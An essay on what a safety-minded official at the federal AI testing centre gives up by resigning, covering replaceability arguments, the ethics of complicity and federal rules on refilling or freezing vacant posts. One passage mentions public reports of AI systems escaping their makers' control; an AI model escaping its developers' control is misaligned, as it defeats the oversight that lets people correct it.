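# Who replaces a safety-minded official who resigns, and what staying is worth

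## The question an official faces before resigning

A machine-learning specialist is thinking of leaving her job testing AI models for the United States government. She works at the federal AI testing centre, a small unit of the Commerce Department that measures what new AI systems can do, including whether they could help someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. The department created the centre in November 2023, under President Biden, as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and since autumn 2026 it has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It reports to the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's measurement and standards laboratory. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety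 Are Reporting* (2026) put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

Her job resembles one that NIST advertised on the centre's Frontier Assessment team. She evaluates American and foreign models, builds the evaluation software, helps colleagues assess cyber, biological and chemical risks, and briefs officials elsewhere in government. She took the job because she wanted AI development to go safely, and she now believes that the leaders of the administration she serves oppose that aim or give it little weight.

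An official considering resignation has to work out what will happen to her post once she has gone and what she would do instead. She can easily mistake an answer to one question for an answer to both. If she concludes that somebody else will do the testing, she still does not know whether her next job would be worth more. If an outside evaluator (an organisation that tests AI systems and is independent of government and AI developers) has offered her a job, she knows roughly what she would do there, but not what the government would lose.

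Direct value is what an official achieves in the post, including what would have happened without her. The counterfactual value of staying is her direct value minus the expected value of whatever follows in the post if she leaves. Suppose her work is worth 100 units a year and a successor's would be worth 60. Her direct value is 100, and the counterfactual value of staying is 40. Replaceability, an idea with a long history in career advice, is how close the post's results would be to hers if the next most likely person, or nobody, held it.

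She should compare her outside options with the counterfactual value of staying, which is 40 units a year. If work at the outside evaluator would add 50 units a year that nobody else would have supplied, she does more good by leaving. But if the government would leave her post empty, the counterfactual value of staying rises to 100, and she does more good by staying, even though her ability and the outside offer are unchanged.

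### What can happen to the post

A resignation can have five outcomes. The table continues the example with invented figures and splits vacancies by whether anyone covers the work.

| What follows | Value of the post afterwards, per year | Counterfactual value of staying, per year |
|---|---|---|
| An equally expert successor | 100 | 0 |
| A less expert successor | 60 | 40 |
| A successor opposed to the work | −20 | 120 |
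| A vacancy that nobody covers | 0 | 100 |
| A vacancy with an acting official | 20 | 80 |
| Abolition of the post | 0 | 100, and for longer |

If the successor is equally expert, the government loses only the weeks spent on handover and learning. A less expert successor keeps the work going at a lower standard. One who opposes the work can be worse than having no successor, because they can cancel tests, withhold findings or endorse weak ones in the office's name, which is why the number for this case is negative. If the post is left vacant, the work stops or falls to colleagues, but a later manager can still fill the post. If the post is abolished, anyone who wants to resume the work must first get the post recreated.

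An acting official temporarily performs the duties of a vacant post, often on top of another job. NIST (2026) announced on 6 July that Arvind Raman, formerly dean of engineering at Purdue University, had become its director. Two weeks later Raman also became acting head of the centre, as Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, and he was still doing both jobs in early November. Temporary arrangements can also last a long time. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects federal networks, had gone nearly 22 months without a permanent director when DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump nominates Palantir security chief Michael LoSapio to lead CISA*, reported a nomination in November 2026. Both are leadership posts, which need at least an acting official because somebody has to sign for an agency, whereas a staff evaluator's vacancy creates no such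 pressure.

If the specialist resigns, her post may stay vacant. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, as updated on 30 September 2026, lists six teams, including Frontier Assessment, and marks them all as not hiring. This evidence is only suggestive, because an office that is not advertising may still replace someone who leaves.

A post can also lose its duties without being abolished. In October 2026, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials of the centre to the White House. If their work goes with them, the posts they leave may be worth little to whoever fills them.

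The outcomes can also follow one another. If the post is empty for six months and then filled by a successor worth 60 units a year, the first year is worth 30, so the counterfactual value of staying for that year is 70. The specialist cannot know which outcome she will get, so she has to weigh them by their probabilities. If there is a three-in-four chance of the successor worth 60 and a one-in-four chance of nobody, the expected value of what follows her departure is 45, and the counterfactual value of staying is 55.

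Calling a successor "less expert" is informative only if one says at what. Chris Fall directed the centre from April to July 2026. According to Bennet, his career included the Office of Naval Research, the Energy Department's agency for advanced energy projects, its Office of Science and three years as a vice president at the research organisation MITRE. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes a Commerce Department spokesman as saying that Fall brought "the scientific leadership needed" for evaluating the most advanced models. His record supports that claim if it refers to running research organisations. Paul Christiano had a different qualification when he became the centre's head of AI safety in 2024, with the task of designing and conducting the tests himself. The Commerce Department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion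 of U.S. AI Safety Institute* describes him as a computer scientist who had run a research team at OpenAI and started a programme of independent model evaluations.

The two men held different posts, and Christiano worked under a director, so the comparison does not prove that the government replaced a tester with an administrator. But it does illustrate that testing and administration are different skills. A gifted tester may be very bad at handling budgets, and a capable research administrator may secure a budget and keep AI companies cooperating while knowing little about whether a test measures what it is supposed to.

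Jobs further down the organisation require narrower knowledge. For a senior evaluator of biological AI models, NIST gave "having authored a widely-used benchmark or model" as an example of the experience it wanted. It also cited a "severe shortage of candidates", but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because NIST also used the shortage to justify a faster hiring procedure.

So the specialist should break her 100 units down by task. Perhaps 70 come from designing tests and 30 from explaining the results to the rest of government. A former programme manager might explain the results equally well but supply only 30 of the 70 units from designing tests, which is one way a successor could be worth 60.

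### Who picks the successor

The answer depends on the kind of appointment, and the rules give the administration far more say over some posts than others.

Political appointees are officials whom the administration chooses and can remove. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Categories of Federal Civil Service Employment* (2026), the President or his delegates generally appoint them, and they have no expectation of staying beyond that administration. Some need Senate confirmation. Most below the top ranks hold Schedule C posts, which involve setting policy or working in close confidence with an agency's leaders, and they lack the notice and appeal rights that protect most career staff. When one resigns, the same leadership chooses the replacement, and if it disliked the official's work, it can pick someone who shares that view.

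A career official is a civil servant hired on merit who normally stays when the administration changes. In the ordinary competitive procedure, an official inside the agency chooses from at least three candidates for each post. Once an employee has completed a probationary year, the agency must give her 30 days' written notice before removing her, and she can appeal to an independent board. In June 2026, however, President Trump moved about 8,000 policy-related career posts into a new category, Schedule Policy/Career, which has different removal procedures.

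The Senior Executive Service, a corps of about 6,600 senior managers, has two types of position. Only a career appointee may fill a "career reserved" position, but an agency may put either a career or a political appointee in a "general" one. About half of all positions are general, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Senior Executive Service* (2026). Political appointees of the usual kind may make up no more than 10% of the corps across the government and 25% of the positions in any one agency. A career executive who resigns from a general position may therefore give the administration a political appointment it did not have before. Even where the successor must be a career appointee, boards inside the agency review the candidates, and in January 2025 President Trump told agencies to give political appointees the majority on those boards.

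Term appointees are specialists hired for a fixed period, often under special hiring authority. The centre's Frontier Assessment notice appears to describe such an appointment, since NIST stated that it could run for up to four years without a new competition. A selecting official receives all applicants who meet the minimum requirements, unranked. That official can favour technical skill if management allows it, or can leave the post unfilled. A new hire may have to serve a one-year trial, after which the job ends unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping the employee serves the public interest.

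A term appointee who resigns with eight months left gives up about eight months of work and any chance of an extension. A comparison based on a whole career would overstate the value of staying.

Fellows and staff on loan work in an agency while another institution employs or sponsors them. Rob Reich, a political scientist, advised the centre in 2024 while on public service leave from Stanford University. NIST also takes in researchers through universities that hold an award under its Professional Research Experience Program; Morgan State University listed one such place as *GenAI Evaluation Computer Scientist*. NIST advertised a renewable one-year place for 2027 in another group, which studies how people use AI, and specified that the holder would not be a federal employee. When such a person leaves, there may be no federal vacancy to fill. Another fellow comes if the agency still wants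 one and the sponsoring programme still has money and candidates. The work ends if the administration lets the arrangement lapse, even if it never decides to cut the work.

### Resignation, protest and removal

People leave government in different ways, and evidence about one kind of departure is a poor guide to another. In an ordinary resignation, the official chooses to leave and makes no public issue of it. She can pick the date, write down how the tests work and suggest a successor. The aftermath shows how the agency handles a vacancy it did not plan.

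Unlike a resignation, a removal starts with the administration wanting a different person, or nobody, in the post, and it may already have a replacement ready. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct the centre. According to Mitchell, it selected Fall instead while Burns was still completing the formalities to start. When Fall resigned three months later, the department had no permanent successor to announce, so the quick replacement of Burns is a poor guide to how promptly the centre refills its posts.

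The description of an exit may not show whether the official resigned or was removed. A department official told Mitchell only that Commerce had decided to move in a different direction. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* counts Burns among the directors who resigned, but also relays a Washington Post account that he was asked to leave after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman writing to the Commerce Secretary, described him as "ousted" after four days. A resignation that the employer demanded should count as a removal when predicting what follows an official's own decision to leave.

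Fall's case is less clear. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described his departure as abrupt, but according to Bennet, a department official indicated that everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was interim. If the official is right, Fall's exit was closer to the end of a term than to an unexpected resignation, and the department had three months' warning that it would need a replacement.

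A resignation in protest is also meant to change policy by making the reasons public. If it succeeds, part of its value comes from outside the post. It may also lead the administration to choose the next person for loyalty, or to distrust the colleagues who remain. These considerations do not apply to a quiet departure. The Associated Press reported that President Trump made a series of policy changes after an Anthropic engineer resigned with a warning about the dangers of AI. But alarming reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control were also reaching the public around that time, so the timing alone does not show that the resignation caused the changes. The engineer also left a company, so the case is not evidence of whom the government would appoint after an official resigned with a similar warning.

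## The argument from replaceability and its corrections

Replaceability was one of the first ideas of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation founded in 2012. It explained the idea with the example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. Her real contribution is smaller than 100 lives, because if she had turned the job down, another surgeon would probably have taken it and saved many of the same patients.

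The difference a person makes by taking a job depends on how well the next candidate would have done it. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013), the philosopher William MacAskill imagined a charity worker who saves ten lives a week. If the next candidate would have saved nine, she makes a difference of one life a week. This was one of MacAskill's reasons for thinking that a typical graduate would do more good by taking a highly paid job and donating much of the salary. Somebody else would do the charity work almost as well, but whoever else took the highly paid job would probably donate little.

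In July 2015 Benjamin Todd, who had written a master's thesis on replaceability, published a correction for 80,000 Hours, *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*. He had seen people misuse the argument when considering jobs. They ignored the harm they would do in a harmful job, or assumed they would achieve little in a valuable one, because somebody else would do the same work anyway. Todd replied that replaceability shows only that a person's true impact is less than it appears, not how much less. If the true impact is half the apparent one, half of a large benefit or harm is still large.

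Todd also thought that skilled people were harder to replace than the surgeon example implied. If a skilled candidate declines an offer, the employer may find nobody suitable at the same salary and leave the job unfilled. Even if it finds someone, the top candidate is often much better than the next. His evidence was that organisations often said they found it very hard to hire. That is suggestive, but employers can complain of a shortage and still fill the job eventually, and he gave no figures for how many jobs stayed empty.

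Todd apologised for the simpler version of the argument, which he feared had discouraged some people from joining organisations that do important work. He advised readers to investigate the particular case, for example by asking an employer what it would do if it could not hire them. Similarly, an official who is thinking of resigning can ask her manager whether the agency would let the office advertise her post and who would be likely to apply.

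### What happens when one worker withdraws

For an occupation with an ordinary labour market, economists can estimate how many jobs disappear when someone leaves. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (2014) examined how many jobs are added when someone joins an occupation, and the same reasoning applies in reverse when someone leaves.

When a worker withdraws, employers have one worker fewer than they want at the current pay, so they offer slightly more. The higher pay attracts some people from other work and leads some employers to hire fewer workers. Economists measure these two responses with elasticities. The elasticity of supply, e_s, is the percentage by which the number of people willing to do the work rises when pay rises by 1%. The elasticity of demand, e_d, is the percentage by which the number of workers employers want falls when pay rises by 1%.

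Suppose that N people do this kind of work and pay rises by a small fraction x. The rise brings in N × e_s × x new workers and eliminates N × e_d × x jobs. Pay stops rising when the two together make up for the one worker who left:

N × e_s × x + N × e_d × x = 1

This means that x = 1 / (N × (e_s + e_d)). Employment therefore falls by N × e_d × x, which simplifies to:

e_d / (e_s + e_d)

In an invented example, 1,000 AI evaluators earn $100,000 each, e_s is 1.5 and e_d is 0.5. A 1% pay rise would attract 15 people and eliminate 5 jobs, closing a gap of 20 workers. Closing a gap of one would take a twentieth of that rise, or $50 a year, which would attract 0.75 of a person and eliminate 0.25 of a job. These fractions are averages, so if four evaluators left on separate occasions, employers would replace about three and cut one job.

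The 2014 article uses diagrams instead of this formula but reaches the same results. If employers want the same number of workers whatever the pay, e_d is zero and no job disappears. If they would drop the job rather than pay any more, e_d is infinite and one job disappears. If the two elasticities are equal, half a job disappears. Kuhn's *Replaceability arguments are overblown* uses the same fraction for a different quantity, the share of the gains from an extra applicant that goes to applicants instead of firms.

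It is much harder to know what numbers to put in. The 2014 article tentatively suggests less than half a job for banking and consultancy, where people can easily move to other work, and between half a job and one for charities, because people who want that kind of work tend to stay when pay falls. Todd, commenting on Kuhn's post, gave a range of 0.2 to 0.8 for ordinary job markets. Even for nurses, whom economists have studied closely, the estimates disagree. One study that the 2014 article cites put the elasticity of nurses' supply to a single hospital at between 1.3 and 3.8, and a later one put it at 0.1. If the elasticity of demand were 1, a supply elasticity of 3.8 would mean that 0.2 of a job disappears when a nurse leaves, and a supply elasticity of 0.1 would mean that 0.9 does.

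### Why one government post does not fit the formula

The formula assumes that employers can adjust pay by tiny amounts and add or drop jobs until supply matches demand. The specialist's managers can do little of either. Government rules constrain her pay, so they cannot offer another $50 to attract the next candidate, and a headcount limit caps how many people they may employ.

The 2014 article does discuss occupations with a fixed number of places, such as training posts for British barristers. Those posts have more applicants than places, so if one trainee withdraws, the next applicant takes the place and the number of barristers stays the same. A headcount limit works like this only if the agency may refill the post. If the limit falls whenever somebody leaves, or a freeze stops the agency from hiring, the office loses the whole post. When the specialist leaves, the office therefore loses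 either one job or none, depending on what her managers or the officials above them decide. She cannot predict that decision from elasticities and has to estimate the probability of a refill from the agency's hiring rules and its leaders' wishes.

Very specialised work raises a different problem. Kuhn noted that some firms, such as the trading firm Jane Street, hire everyone who meets their standard instead of filling a set number of places. If a qualified person declines, the firm has one fewer employee. Paul Christiano, who later became the federal testing centre's head of AI safety, replied under Kuhn's post that even these firms probably raise their standard as a field becomes crowded and lower it as people leave. If so, the result over time is close to ordinary supply and demand. This is plausible for an industry over several years, but it doesn't help the specialist much, because her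 term may end before the adjustment reaches her office.

The formula also treats workers as interchangeable, but the specialist's successor may be worth 60 units where she was worth 100. And it describes someone who leaves the occupation. If the specialist joins an outside evaluator, she will still be testing AI models, so the country may have as many evaluators as before, but one fewer in government.

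### A chain of three people

A successor usually comes from another job, which somebody else may then have to fill. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, called this the "Iteration Effect" and argued that comparing a person with her immediate replacement was too simple. Economists would call the result a displacement chain, the series of moves that follows when one person takes or leaves a job.

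Suppose the specialist, whose work is worth 100 units a year, resigns and the government replaces her with a university researcher whose work in the post is worth 60. His research at the university was worth 50, and the university replaces him with a software engineer from a bank, whose research is worth 35. The engineer's work at the bank did nothing for AI safety, so the chain can stop there. The government loses 40 units a year and the university loses 15, for a total of 55. The counterfactual value of staying covers only the 40 lost in the post, so it understates the total loss by 15.

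If the government leaves the post empty instead, the researcher stays at the university and the engineer stays at the bank. The loss is 100 units, all of it in the government. So filling the post reduces the loss by 45 units in this example, although the new evaluator's own work is worth 60.

The specialist starts another chain of replacements when she takes her next job. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a software developer who joins one charity. The runner-up takes a job at a second charity that would have gone to a weaker developer, who in turn takes a job at a third charity that would have gone to someone barely qualified. All three charities gain a little. Similarly, if the specialist beats another good candidate to a job at an outside evaluator, that candidate can do useful work elsewhere, perhaps even in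 the federal post the specialist left.

But the forum post covers only people who share the same values, and it explicitly excludes party politics, where the next candidate may want something different. That exception matters under a hostile administration, which may pass over the candidate she has freed. He may also prefer a better-paid job that does nothing for safety. Moves beyond the first one or two are also hard to predict. The specialist can reasonably ask where her likely successor would come from, but she could only guess at the value of the fifth person in the chain.

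### How the argument cuts both ways

The specialist's case for staying is weaker if her likely successor is good, and stronger if the successor is bad or no one would replace her. Staying can even have negative counterfactual value, when her leaving would give the job to a colleague who would do it better.

She can also make either of the mistakes Todd described. She might assume, without checking, that the government will hire somebody just as good, so nothing will be lost if she resigns. Or she might tell herself that it does not matter what she does in the post because somebody worse would replace her. The prospect of a worse replacement is a reason to hold the post, but it does not excuse whatever she does in it.

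### "If I leave, someone worse will come"

Bernard Williams (1973) gave the best-known example of someone in this position in *Utilitarianism*, written with J. J. C. Smart. George has just finished a PhD in chemistry. He is in poor health and cannot find work, and his wife's job strains the family in ways that harm their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George says he cannot accept because he opposes such warfare. The older man replies that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that if George refuses, the job will go to a chemist who has no such scruples and would pursue the research with more zeal.

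A utilitarian, who judges an action by how much good or harm results from it, would tell George to take the job. Williams thought many people would doubt that this was right. He traced the utilitarian answer to a doctrine he called negative responsibility, which holds that if only outcomes matter, people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. George would then be as responsible for the zealous chemist's research as for his own. Williams took seriously the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we ourselves do. He connected this with integrity, which depends on how a person's actions relate to their projects and convictions.

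A utilitarian might answer the objection by adding George's misery to the calculation. Williams replied that this misunderstands the misery, which George would feel because he thinks the work is wrong. If the utilitarian is right that George ought to take the job, the feeling is irrational by utilitarian standards and should count for little. If George is right, he is responding to something the calculation has left out.

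The specialist resembles George only in part. George opposes the laboratory's purpose, whereas she believes in testing AI models and objects to the people in charge. Most of her work raises no question of integrity. She is in George's position only when a superior asks her to do something she thinks is wrong, such as withholding a finding or signing a report on a test she knows is weak, and she expects that a successor would do it without hesitation.

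Jonathan Glover (1975), in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, examined the excuse that somebody else will do it anyway. He thought it very difficult to challenge for anyone who judges decisions wholly or mainly by their consequences, as he broadly did. But he looked beyond immediate consequences. Acts of moral independence, he wrote, "help to create a climate where social pressures are less". If the specialist refuses to withhold a finding, her manager may get a colleague to do it, but the next person he asks may find it easier to refuse. Williams thought that people influence others by example only if their acts are public enough and they have enough standing, and he considered George too obscure. By that test, a director's refusal would have more influence than a staff evaluator's.

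### The consequentialist reply

MacAskill answered Williams with the case of an altruistic engineer who takes a job at a petrochemical company so that she can donate her salary. If she causes no more pollution than the person who would otherwise have had the job, her decision makes nobody worse off, and her donations help other people. He noted that Williams had accepted similar reasoning in another example. Jim, a traveller, comes across soldiers who are about to shoot twenty captives, and their captain offers to free the other nineteen if Jim shoots one. Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right about Jim, but he disputed that asking the utilitarian's questions was enough to settle the matter.

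MacAskill also used the real case of Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, used the money to save 1,200 Jews, and deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than a replacement would have. MacAskill was willing to grant that George had a strong reason to refuse his job, but he denied that integrity always requires people to avoid work they find repugnant. He gave the example of Friedrich Engels, who hated working for a capitalist firm but did it to pay for Karl Marx's research. According to MacAskill, this showed more integrity than refusing would have.

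These examples show that it can be right to work for a bad organisation. But Schindler did good because he did the job differently from how a replacement would have. If an official follows every instruction exactly as her successor would, she prevents nothing, and she has done the harm herself. To justify staying by arguing that someone worse would replace her, she should be able to say what that person would do that she does not. In its 2015 correction, 80,000 Hours made the related point that it is wrong to shoot someone even if a hitman is about to shoot them anyway.

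### Complicity inside a government

Responsibility is hard to assign in a government because many people contribute to each decision. Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). A misleading test report might pass through an evaluator, a team leader, a director and a press office, and each could point to the others. Thompson argued for judging officials individually, by what they caused and whether they acted willingly, and rejected the usual solutions of assigning responsibility by rank or to the organisation as a whole. An evaluator who says that a colleague would have signed the report anyway is denying that she made a difference to the result, but not that she signed it willingly, knowing it was misleading.

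People may also judge themselves too kindly when many share the blame. They can feel fully responsible for the good they do but less burdened by shared harm, according to a post on the Uehiro Centre's ethics blog that criticised the use of replaceability to defend careers in finance. An official could make the same mistake by taking full credit for the tests she runs and only a small part of the blame for how the administration misuses them.

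David Luban's *Complicity and Lesser Evils* (2021) considers officials who serve a government they find morally abhorrent. If they stay, they may be able to soften its policies and defend the rule of law. But they may also become complicit and grow used to wrongdoing, and their presence helps their colleagues grow used to it. Luban examines two lawyers who kept government jobs in the Third Reich, Bernhard Lösener and Helmuth James von Moltke, both of whom arguably saved lives. He tests their cases against the philosopher Hannah Arendt's claim that officials who stay are deceiving themselves, because obedience is support.

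Luban had earlier given much blunter advice in Just Security about serving in the first Trump administration: "Don't tell yourself you can tame the beast, because the beast will tame you." Nazi Germany is a deliberately extreme case, very far from an administration that gives little weight to AI safety, but people can grow used to wrongdoing under much milder governments. Erica Newland (2021), a career lawyer at the Justice Department for the first two years of Trump's first term, recognised in Luban's article the choice that she and her colleagues had faced.

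MacAskill took a similar risk seriously for people in lucrative careers, whose colleagues might wear down their ideals. He suggested that they announce their intentions publicly so that it would be embarrassing to abandon them. An official can similarly write down in advance which instructions she would refuse and give the list to a friend outside the agency. If she later argues that one of those instructions is acceptable, the friend can ask what has changed.

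Bilsky and Davidson, in *Legal Ethics in Authoritarian Legality*, criticised Luban's approach as too focused on the individual. The same criticism applies to the argument from replaceability. Suppose ten evaluators each believe that someone worse would replace them. Each may be right about their own post. But if all ten stay, they may lend their good reputation to an office whose leaders misuse its findings. If all ten threatened to leave together, the leaders might give way because they could not replace them all. An official who considers only her own post will miss this possibility, though she would need some reason to think her colleagues would join her.

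The consequentialist reply refutes the view that a decent official must always resign from a government she opposes, but it does not excuse her from judging what she does in the post. She can stay because she fears a worse successor and still refuse to withhold a finding. If her manager then replaces her with someone who will withhold it, a consequentialist will count that as a bad result of her refusal, and perhaps a serious one. But the manager will have chosen to replace her. Williams made the same point when he wrote that the captain in Jim's story would be lying if he said Jim's refusal left him no alternative.

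## How a federal technical post is refilled, frozen or abolished

When the specialist resigns, her manager cannot automatically advertise her job. The office may still have her salary in its budget but lack permission to spend it on a successor. Under the rules of late 2026, a committee made up mostly of political appointees normally has to approve a backfill, which means hiring someone into a post that another person has left. The manager then has to advertise the job, assess the applicants, choose one and get that person through vetting, and the post can disappear at any of these steps.

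| Step | Who decides | How the post can disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Budget and headcount | Congress, the White House budget office and the department | The money goes elsewhere, or the staffing plan omits the post |
| Approval | The department's hiring committee | The committee refuses, or the request never reaches it |
| Advertising | The manager and personnel staff | They redesign the job for other work, or never publish it |
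| Assessment | Personnel staff and technical experts | Nobody passes, and the office does not try again |
| Selection | The manager and agency leaders | The leaders reject every finalist |
| Offer and vetting | The candidate and the investigators | The candidate withdraws or fails the checks, or a new freeze begins |

### From the resignation letter to a successor's first day

Congress sets NIST's budget, but an adequate budget does not guarantee that NIST may replace the people who leave. Congress largely rejected the cuts that President Trump proposed for science agencies in fiscal 2026 (Government Executive, 2026). Those agencies still lost nearly 118,000 employees between September 2024 and February 2026, according to an estimate relayed by the American Institute of Physics (AIP, 2026).

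An agency's permission to hire depends on the Annual Staffing Plan it prepares with the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel agency, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. OPM director Kupor's *Guidance on Annual Staffing Plans* (2026) set a deadline of 30 September 2026, the day before fiscal 2027 began, for that year's plans. Each plan forecasts hires by quarter and by component or mission area. If the specialist resigns in November, the Commerce Department probably assumed in its plan that she would stay. Her manager will have to use one of the hires already forecast or ask the department to amend the plan, which it can do in coordination with OPM and OMB. An official who expects to leave can therefore help her office by telling her manager before the plan is due.

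Her departure also makes the post easier to abolish. While she holds it, the agency can abolish it only by moving her or following layoff rules, which entitle employees to notice and rank them for retention. Once she leaves, the agency can abolish it without laying anyone off. Agencies have to use their staffing plans to look for duplicative or unnecessary positions, and vacant ones are easier to cut.

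If the headcount remains, the manager needs approval from the agency's Strategic Hiring Committee. Under Vought and Kupor's (2025) *Guidance on Executive Order 14356, Ensuring Continued Accountability in Federal Hiring*, each committee should have five to nine members, most of them non-career appointees, and a non-career chair, preferably the deputy secretary or the chief of staff. Committees should use their own judgement instead of routinely deferring to hiring managers. Agencies may submit vacancies in batches and create subcommittees for their components. OPM's *Guidance on Agency Leadership Involvement in Implementing the Merit Hiring Plan* (2026) likewise allows one committee at headquarters and another in a component such as NIST.

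The specialist's manager may therefore have to persuade people who know little about testing AI models and who answer to the leaders she distrusts. The committee must notify OPM of the hires it approves, but the order does not require it to report refusals, so outsiders may be unable to tell a refused backfill from a slow one.

With approval, the manager and personnel staff write a job description and a public notice. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Hiring Process for Positions in the Competitive Civil Service* describes publishing a vacancy as one of the government-wide requirements for ordinary competitive hiring. At this stage, the manager might keep the position but change the job from testing to coordinating with AI companies, because that is the work the committee was willing to approve, and nobody would then do the specialist's tests.

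Applicants then face an assessment. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Hiring Process Map Permitting Workforce* (2024), 90% of announcements for competitive jobs open to the public had relied solely on a self-assessment questionnaire and a personnel officer's review of the applicant's résumé. For fiscal 2027 Kupor wants agencies to assess every external hire with something more demanding, such as a structured interview, a work sample or an evaluation by subject experts. This should help an office that needs an expert, because a personnel officer may not be able to tell from a résumé whether someone can design a good biological-risk test. But these assessments work only if the office still has an expert to judge the answers. If the departing specialist was the only one, it would help if she wrote the exercise before leaving.

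The Merit Hiring Plan, which the White House and OPM issued in May 2025, calls on agency leaders to act as a hiring committee, both in approving a vacancy and in choosing the candidate once the manager has finalists. Leaders who let NIST advertise an evaluator's job can therefore still reject the person NIST wants to hire.

The chosen candidate accepts a tentative offer and goes through background checks, including a security clearance if the job involves classified information. By the federation's figures, agencies took an average of 55 days to get from a hiring request to an accepted offer, and another 46 days to get the person into the job. A machine-learning expert with other offers may not wait that long. A successor who does take the job may also leave soon, as 33,802 civil servants quit in fiscal 2023 after less than a year of service.

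### How long hiring takes

The latest official average time to hire a federal employee is 87 days, down from 101 in fiscal 2024. OPM's *FY 2026-2027 Agency Priority Goals* (2026) set a target of 80 days. Adam Starr, OPM's chief information officer, called the 87-day average "whopping" in *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, an article that accompanied Kupor's memo of 27 August 2026, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*.

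The gap after a resignation is usually longer than the average time-to-hire. OPM's *Time-to-Hire data* covers the period from when someone validates the manager's need to hire and enters the action in the system until the new employee's first day. The average omits any earlier wait for permission and, because it covers only completed hires, vacancies that nobody ever fills.

If a successor worth 60 units a year starts 87 days after the specialist leaves, he produces about 46 units in the first year. The counterfactual value of her staying for that year is then 54 units, compared with 40 if he started immediately. If the manager first spends three months getting permission to fill the post, the successor produces about 31 units and the value of staying rises to 69. If the committee refuses permission, the value is 100. Her office's chances of approval therefore matter more to her decision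 than the speed of federal recruitment.

### From the hiring freeze to the staffing plans

President Trump froze federal civilian hiring on 20 January 2025. *Agency Workforce Changes* (2026), from Congress's audit office, the GAO, lists exemptions for immigration enforcement, national security, public safety and seasonal jobs, and for cases where a limit would conflict with the law. On 15 October 2025, the day the freeze was due to expire, Trump signed an order that, according to Government Executive (2025), effectively extended it indefinitely and added requirements for agencies seeking exceptions.

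Executive Order 14210, of 11 February 2025, limited agencies to one hire for every four people who left. The limit applied to an agency's total, so an agency that lost 40 people from ordinary posts could hire up to ten, and its leaders could put all ten in one office.

In November 2025, Vought and Kupor narrowed the rule that allowed no more than one hire for every four departures. It would bind an agency only until the agency submitted its first staffing plan, due on 1 December. Until then, the agency could count only departures from the current fiscal year. An agency that had lost 400 people in fiscal 2025 and 40 so far in fiscal 2026 could make ten hires, not 110.

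The October order, Executive Order 14356, is the main rule still in force. The White House's *Ensuring Continued Accountability in Federal Hiring* (2025) bars agencies from filling a vacant civilian position or creating a new one except as the order allows or the law requires. An agency can hire once its committee agrees, so this is not a complete freeze. But a vacant post stays vacant by default, and the official who wants to fill it has to justify doing so.

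Kupor's July 2026 guidance still treats the order as binding but omits the one-for-four ratio from its targets for fiscal 2027. The ratio has therefore lapsed for an agency that has submitted a staffing plan, although the plan may impose a limit just as strict. On 2 July, OPM also proposed a regulation that would add the plans and quarterly reviews to its permanent rules, but it was not yet final when Kupor wrote.

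### Exemptions and technical hiring routes

The October order exempts positions related to national security. The specialist's manager could argue that her post qualifies because she tests for cyber and biological risks. He cannot decide this himself, because agencies have to consult OPM about how far the exemption extends. If OPM agrees, the office can refill her post without the committee. The argument will be harder to make if her work has been described to the department mainly as support for American industry.

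The head of an executive department can also approve a particular hire, so a Commerce Secretary who values the testing centre can save a single post there. OPM's director can grant exemptions too. The order does not apply to work that moves to the Executive Office of the President, which would matter if the reported transfer of the centre's senior officials to the White House goes ahead.

Political appointments are much easier to make. The order does not cover non-career members of the Senior Executive Service or Schedule C appointees, and it does not limit other non-career hires if a presidential appointee approves them. An administration can therefore bring a political adviser into the centre while the vacancy for a career evaluator waits for the committee.

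The manager may find it quickest to reassign someone, which the order permits for an agency's highest-priority needs. If a colleague from another NIST laboratory takes over the tests, the specialist's work continues, but the colleague's laboratory loses a researcher it may be unable to replace. The chain of replacements then ends with an empty post elsewhere in government. The order also forbids agencies to use outside contracts to get around its intent, so the office cannot pay a contractor to fill the specialist's post. The order applies however an agency is funded, so the office cannot avoid the limit by finding another source of money.

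Special hiring routes help mainly with the later steps. According to Government Executive's *OPM authorizes hiring flexibilities for AI* (2024), OPM authorised direct hiring for certain AI jobs across the government in January 2024, along with temporary appointments under a category called Schedule A. Direct hiring lets an agency skip much of the ordinary ranking of candidates. OPM created both routes to carry out an order by President Biden that Trump has since revoked, so a manager should check whether a given authority still covers the post, although Kupor's 2026 guidance mentions direct hiring as a current procedure. A manager who can hire faster still needs approval to hire. By the federation's figures, 26% of hiring managers in fiscal 2024 were unaware of the flexibilities open to them.

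The government has become keener to recruit technologists since the cuts of 2025. Fortune (2026) described a recruitment push aimed at young workers as a departure from the administration's early efforts to shrink the workforce. Kupor told agencies to reserve positions and money in their fiscal 2027 plans for technology staff, including AI specialists. Agencies can recruit through the US Tech Force, a programme in which OPM assesses candidates and gives agencies a list to choose from. They can also recruit through scholarships that require graduates in AI and cybersecurity to work for government.

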